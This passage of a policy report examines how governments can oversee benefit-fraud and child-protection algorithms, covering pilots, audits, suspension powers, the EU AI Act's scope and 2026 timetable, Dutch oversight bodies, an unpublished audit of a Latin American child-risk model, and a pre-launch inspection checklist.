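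| Pilot with limits set in advance | The agency, while an outsider holds the limits | Weekly results, including wrong flags | Managers choose the limits after seeing the results |
| Independent audit | An auditor the agency can't dismiss | The model, its data, its outcomes, the staff, and a right to publish | The agency keeps the report to itself |
| Continued monitoring | The agency, which sends its figures to the outside body | Random checks and the results of appeals | Nobody reads the figures |
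| Suspension | A body named in law | Power to order a stop within days | The body can only advise |

The assessment should come before the purchase, while the agency can still decide not to buy. A supplier will probably agree to let auditors inspect its model to win the contract, but afterwards it can call the model a trade secret. The assessment should estimate how many people the system will flag wrongly and describe the best alternative that needs no model. An inspector can judge whether an agency takes these assessments seriously by asking for one that led it to cancel or change a purchase.

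A pilot needs numerical limits. Suppose a benefits office tests a model whose flags can lead to suspended payments. The office aims to suspend no more than one in 100 of the correctly paid people the model flags, and it will stop the pilot if it finds 20 wrong suspensions among the first 1,000 such people. This limit would stop about one pilot in 300 if the true rate of wrong suspensions were one in 100, and about 98% of pilots if it were three in 100. Some wrong suspensions come to light weeks later, so the office should keep the pilot small enough for its staff to follow up every case. The pilot also needs an end date so that it doesn't become permanent by default.

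Monitoring continues the same counts after launch. These can change even when the software doesn't, for example if a new law brings in different claimants or an employer changes how it reports wages. The limits from the pilot should therefore stay in force, and a major change to the model should trigger a new audit.

The body that can suspend a system shouldn't depend for its budget on the minister who launched that system. The body can also make mistakes. Stopping a fraud check costs money, and if the Colorado trial's findings hold, stopping a child protection score could lead to more injuries. A suspension order might therefore expire after eight weeks unless a court extends it. For an automatic benefit, the order should stop clawbacks and keep the payments going.

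An agency that can't work without its system will always have a good argument against switching it off. The agency could turn the system off for a week each year to test whether staff can still do the job without it.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and DUO's points rule would probably have fallen outside it. The boundary is unclear, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes expert systems in its list of technologies, and these typically apply rules written by people too.

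The ban on social scoring covers AI that rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, singling someone out for an extra inspection counts as worse treatment. Having a person make the final decision doesn't make the system legal if the score still plays an important enough part.

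Some examples in the guidelines closely resemble real cases. In one, a welfare agency looks for fraud using facts such as a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. In another, a tax authority profiles parents for childcare benefit fraud, stops their payments and refuses them the usual repayment terms. The guidelines still allow a fraud model that uses relevant and lawfully collected data.

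High-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly. The draft isn't binding and has no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), but it is the best guide to how regulators are likely to read the Act. For the kinds of system in earlier sections, it suggests roughly these results:

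| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that flags benefit claims for a fraud check | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a payment, even if an official then takes over |
| AI that grants a benefit without an application | High-risk | Granting counts, even when it helps the person |
| AI that suggests services and pre-fills forms from anonymised data | Not high-risk | It doesn't evaluate who qualifies |
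| A fixed rule that pays when a birth is registered | Probably not AI | People wrote the rule |
| A score that decides which families get scarce support | Probably high-risk | It sets priorities for a service |
| A score that selects families for investigation | Unclear | An investigation is hard to call a benefit or service |

A supplier can avoid the high-risk label if a listed system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as translating an application. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as those that assign personal risk scores.

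### The gap around child protection

The draft guidelines list childcare among the essential social services but don't mention child protection. The list only gives examples, so child protection could still count. But the guidelines describe essential services as ones people apply for or receive to take part in society or live better, and few parents would describe a child protection investigation that way. Another part of the Act covers police who score people as likely victims of crime, but a municipal social work team usually isn't a police force.

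The ban covers the most extreme version. One of the Commission's examples is an agency that profiles families using parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in several settings, then removes children even over minor matters such as missed doctor's appointments. This resembles Gladsaxe's points list, but with a much harsher response.

A European copy of Allegheny's screening tool could therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, while a copy of its Hello Baby programme, which offers voluntary help, would probably have to meet them. This is the wrong way round, and the Commission could fix it in the final guidelines. Until it does, an agency should treat family screening as high-risk.

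### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how officials will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. The body must also register its use of the system in an EU database. Police and migration authorities can use such systems without public disclosure (Thompson, 2024, *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*).

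Most of this was due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council postponed it, partly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Training and other support to help staff understand AI | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
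| Permission to use sensitive data in bias tests | In force, under strict conditions |
| High-risk duties, including the rights assessment | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public systems already in use by then | Due by 2 August 2030 |

The registration duty isn't in the parts of the Act that lawmakers explicitly postponed. But it depends on the high-risk classification, which they did postpone, so agencies probably don't have to register yet. Suppliers who decide that a listed system isn't high-risk will still have to register it, though with less information than before, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

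Under the new dates, an agency that launches a model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while one that launches a month later has to comply from the start. MPs should therefore be suspicious of any launch planned for autumn 2027. A significant change to an older model's design brings the duties forward, which gives the agency a reason to leave a poor design alone.

The permission for bias tests is useful because it now extends beyond suppliers of high-risk systems to the agencies that use them and to other AI systems. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the permission doesn't oblige anyone to run such a test.

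Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs can obtain the documents the Act requires by asking the market surveillance authority. This won't help much until agencies have to write those documents, and access to them doesn't give a watchdog the power to stop a system.

For now, European data protection law is more powerful. It requires an impact assessment before risky uses of personal data, covers fixed rules as well as AI, and lets the data protection authority ban the processing. But the authority has to examine the system first, and in the childcare benefits case that took six years.

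### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It relies on data protection law, a government policy requiring central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, and a legal duty on public bodies to consider equality in everything they do. The Court of Appeal enforced that duty in 2020, when it ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. But somebody had to sue first, and a public body can meet the duty by considering the problem carefully and then going ahead.

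In the United States, an April 2025 White House memorandum told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and stop uses that don't comply. Senior officials in each agency can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind states and counties, which run child protection and many benefits. Families in those programs depend on state law, the courts and the conditions attached to federal grants for protection.

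### How the tools have worked in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has tried several of these tools since the childcare benefits scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, reviewed nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems in central government. Organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register. These findings are strong evidence because the court has legal access to agencies' files, but the court can only report what it finds.

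An entry in the Algorithm Register isn't always useful. *KOT scheme* covers the software that sorts parents who apply for compensation over the scandal. In the entry, the benefits office acknowledges some faults, including payments to parents who weren't entitled to them. In the English version, a machine translation, the office states that an employee reviews every case. But it then describes manual assessment only for parents whom the software doesn't class as clear victims, so readers can't tell whether anyone checks the clear cases.

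The same page of the register lists two other algorithms as "impactful" and in use, but their impact assessment fields are blank. One is a test that probation workers use to spot a possible mild intellectual disability. The agency may have skipped the assessments or just forgotten to enter them, and somebody should have the job of finding out which.

The Dutch data protection authority reports on algorithms as well as enforcing the law. Thompson quotes its verdict from July 2024 that "bitterly little has changed" since the scandal, because municipalities, the police and other bodies were still using discriminatory algorithms in 2023. The authority published another report on 5 March 2026, which covered the governance of algorithms, systemic risks and the use of AI in recruitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026). Parliament can learn about a pattern from a national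 report, but a claimant flagged by a system still needs someone to examine that system.

The state commission against discrimination has also developed a test in which public bodies look for discrimination in their own work over four group sessions. MPs wanted it to be compulsory for all public service providers. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reports that the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, decided in May 2026 to keep it voluntary. He argued that the test is too new, that making it compulsory could weaken its effect, and that some bodies have their own version. His ministry will spend more than 4.3 million euros by 2030 to encourage its use.

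Heerma has a point about compulsion, since officials who don't want to find a problem can sit through four sessions without finding one. But a voluntary test mostly attracts bodies already worried about discrimination. DUO took part in the test's pilot in 2024, the year after it stopped using its discriminatory rule. About 40 bodies used the test in six months. At that rate, it would take more than four years to reach as many bodies as there are Dutch municipalities. A sensible compromise would be to require the test only of bodies that select people for checks, and have an outsider read the results.

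In its final report in June 2026, the commission asked for discrimination assessments across the public sector, an end to profiling and stronger equality law. NL Times' *State Commission* (2026) describes the aim as a government that actively prevents discrimination and promotes equal treatment, rather than merely avoiding discrimination. This would amount in law to an equality duty like Britain's. Such a duty would have helped most at DUO, because the agency would have had to check its rule for discrimination without waiting for lawyers to notice a pattern among their clients. It would work better if a regulator could enforce it, so that students didn't have to go to court.

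### The audit that nobody published

Between 2019 and 2020, the audit firm Eticas examined a national model in Latin America that was meant to find children who needed protection. It worked for the ministry responsible for social and family policy, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the model. Confidentiality rules prevent Eticas from naming the country or the institution. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) publish the findings for the first time in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*.

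The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 facts from seven sources, including school records, criminal records and the census. Every month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for the 5% of children who scored highest.

The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, but officials described the score as the child's risk of harm. The developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best, although other candidates were closer to what they meant by harm. As in Allegheny, the model could learn little about children the agency had never noticed.

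The model's advertised performance was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. But only about three children in 1,000 were separated from their families, and the model missed 27% of them at the threshold for alerts. The audit's figures imply that among 100,000 children, the model would flag 5,000, of whom about 220 would later be separated. More than 95% of the flagged children would stay with their families, though some may still need help.

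The auditors also compared how often the model gave different groups a high score.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Aged 14 to 17, compared with aged 0 to 3 | 2.3 |
| Indigenous children, compared with others | 1.3 |
| Citizens, compared with foreign children | 1.6 |
| A relative had been through the child protection agency, compared with children without one | Almost 9 |

The ratios for age and indigenous status come from dividing the audit's figures, which were 1.8 and 0.77 for the two age groups and 1.0 and 0.78 for indigenous and other children. They don't prove the scores were wrong, because the published summary doesn't show how often children in each group were actually separated. Still, older children have had longer to build up records, and a model that relies on records may overlook a baby in danger.

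The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but the gap appeared anyway. Leaving it out also made the gap harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for testing only. The concern about foreign children was that the model missed them, since many had no national identity number and so probably appeared in few records.

The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, so the figure for the oldest group presumably describes 14- and 15-year-olds. The model still scored the excluded children every month, although nobody could have known how accurate those scores were.

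Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, with recommendations for each problem. The bodies that commissioned the audit never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone followed the recommendations, and they assume the model is still running.

This account comes from the auditor, Eticas, which would benefit if more governments had to commission audits. Outsiders can't check the account against the report, which is still secret. The secrecy is hard to justify, because a parent could hardly use the finding about untested teenagers to cheat the system, and the ministry could have removed details that identified a family.

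By this account, the ministry's audit was thorough and the auditors had good access to data. But it didn't amount to oversight, because nobody outside the commissioning bodies learned what the auditors had found, and nobody had to respond. Galdon Clavell and Magaard mainly emphasize publication, and their comparison case partly supports them. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, for the Inter-American Development Bank, and the full report came out in 2021. Anyone can now read that the system tends to underestimate the risk for younger women, but publication didn't give anyone the power to make hospitals stop using it.

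Civil society groups in Buenos Aires challenged the city's facial recognition system, which could legally search only for fugitives. A judge ordered access for experts, who found that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives. The court had the power to act on this finding, and in 2022 it declared the system unconstitutional. An agency can arrange similar oversight without a lawsuit by writing the auditor's access and the publication date of the audit report into the supplier's contract, and parliament can name a body that must respond to the report within a month.

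### A one-page inspection list

An inspector can use this list before a launch, and a citizen or journalist can send the same questions to the agency. One answer from the last column is enough to delay the launch until the agency fixes the problem.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer that should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be better off, and what result would make you close the system? | The impact assessment, dated before the purchase | No result would close it |
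| Which law allows this use of the data and this action? | The article of the law and the data protection assessment | People agreed by ticking a box they couldn't refuse |
| What exactly does the system predict or detect? | The definition of the target or rule, and what staff are told about it | Staff think it predicts harm or fraud, but it predicts an agency's decision |
| How many flagged people will have nothing wrong? | Counts at the real threshold, with random checks of unflagged cases | A single accuracy figure |
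| Who bears the mistakes? | Wrong flags and later actions, counted by group | "We deleted ethnicity, so it can't discriminate" |
| Does it score anyone it wasn't tested on? | The groups left out of testing, set against the groups it scores | Yes |
| Is it better than what you do now? | A pilot that compares both methods, using the same definition of an error | Nobody has compared them |
| What would stop the pilot? | Numerical limits and an end date, both set before the first result | Managers will decide when they see the results |
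| What happens to someone after a flag? | Staff instructions and 50 complete case files | Payments stop before the person can reply |
| Can that person understand the flag and correct an error? | Real letters, and one correction followed to the original record | Every letter gives the same reason |
| Who audits the system, and who decides whether to publish? | The contract, with the auditor's access and a publication date | The agency or supplier can keep the report secret |
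| Who outside the agency can switch it off? | The legal power, and the result of a week without the system | Nobody, or staff couldn't work without it |
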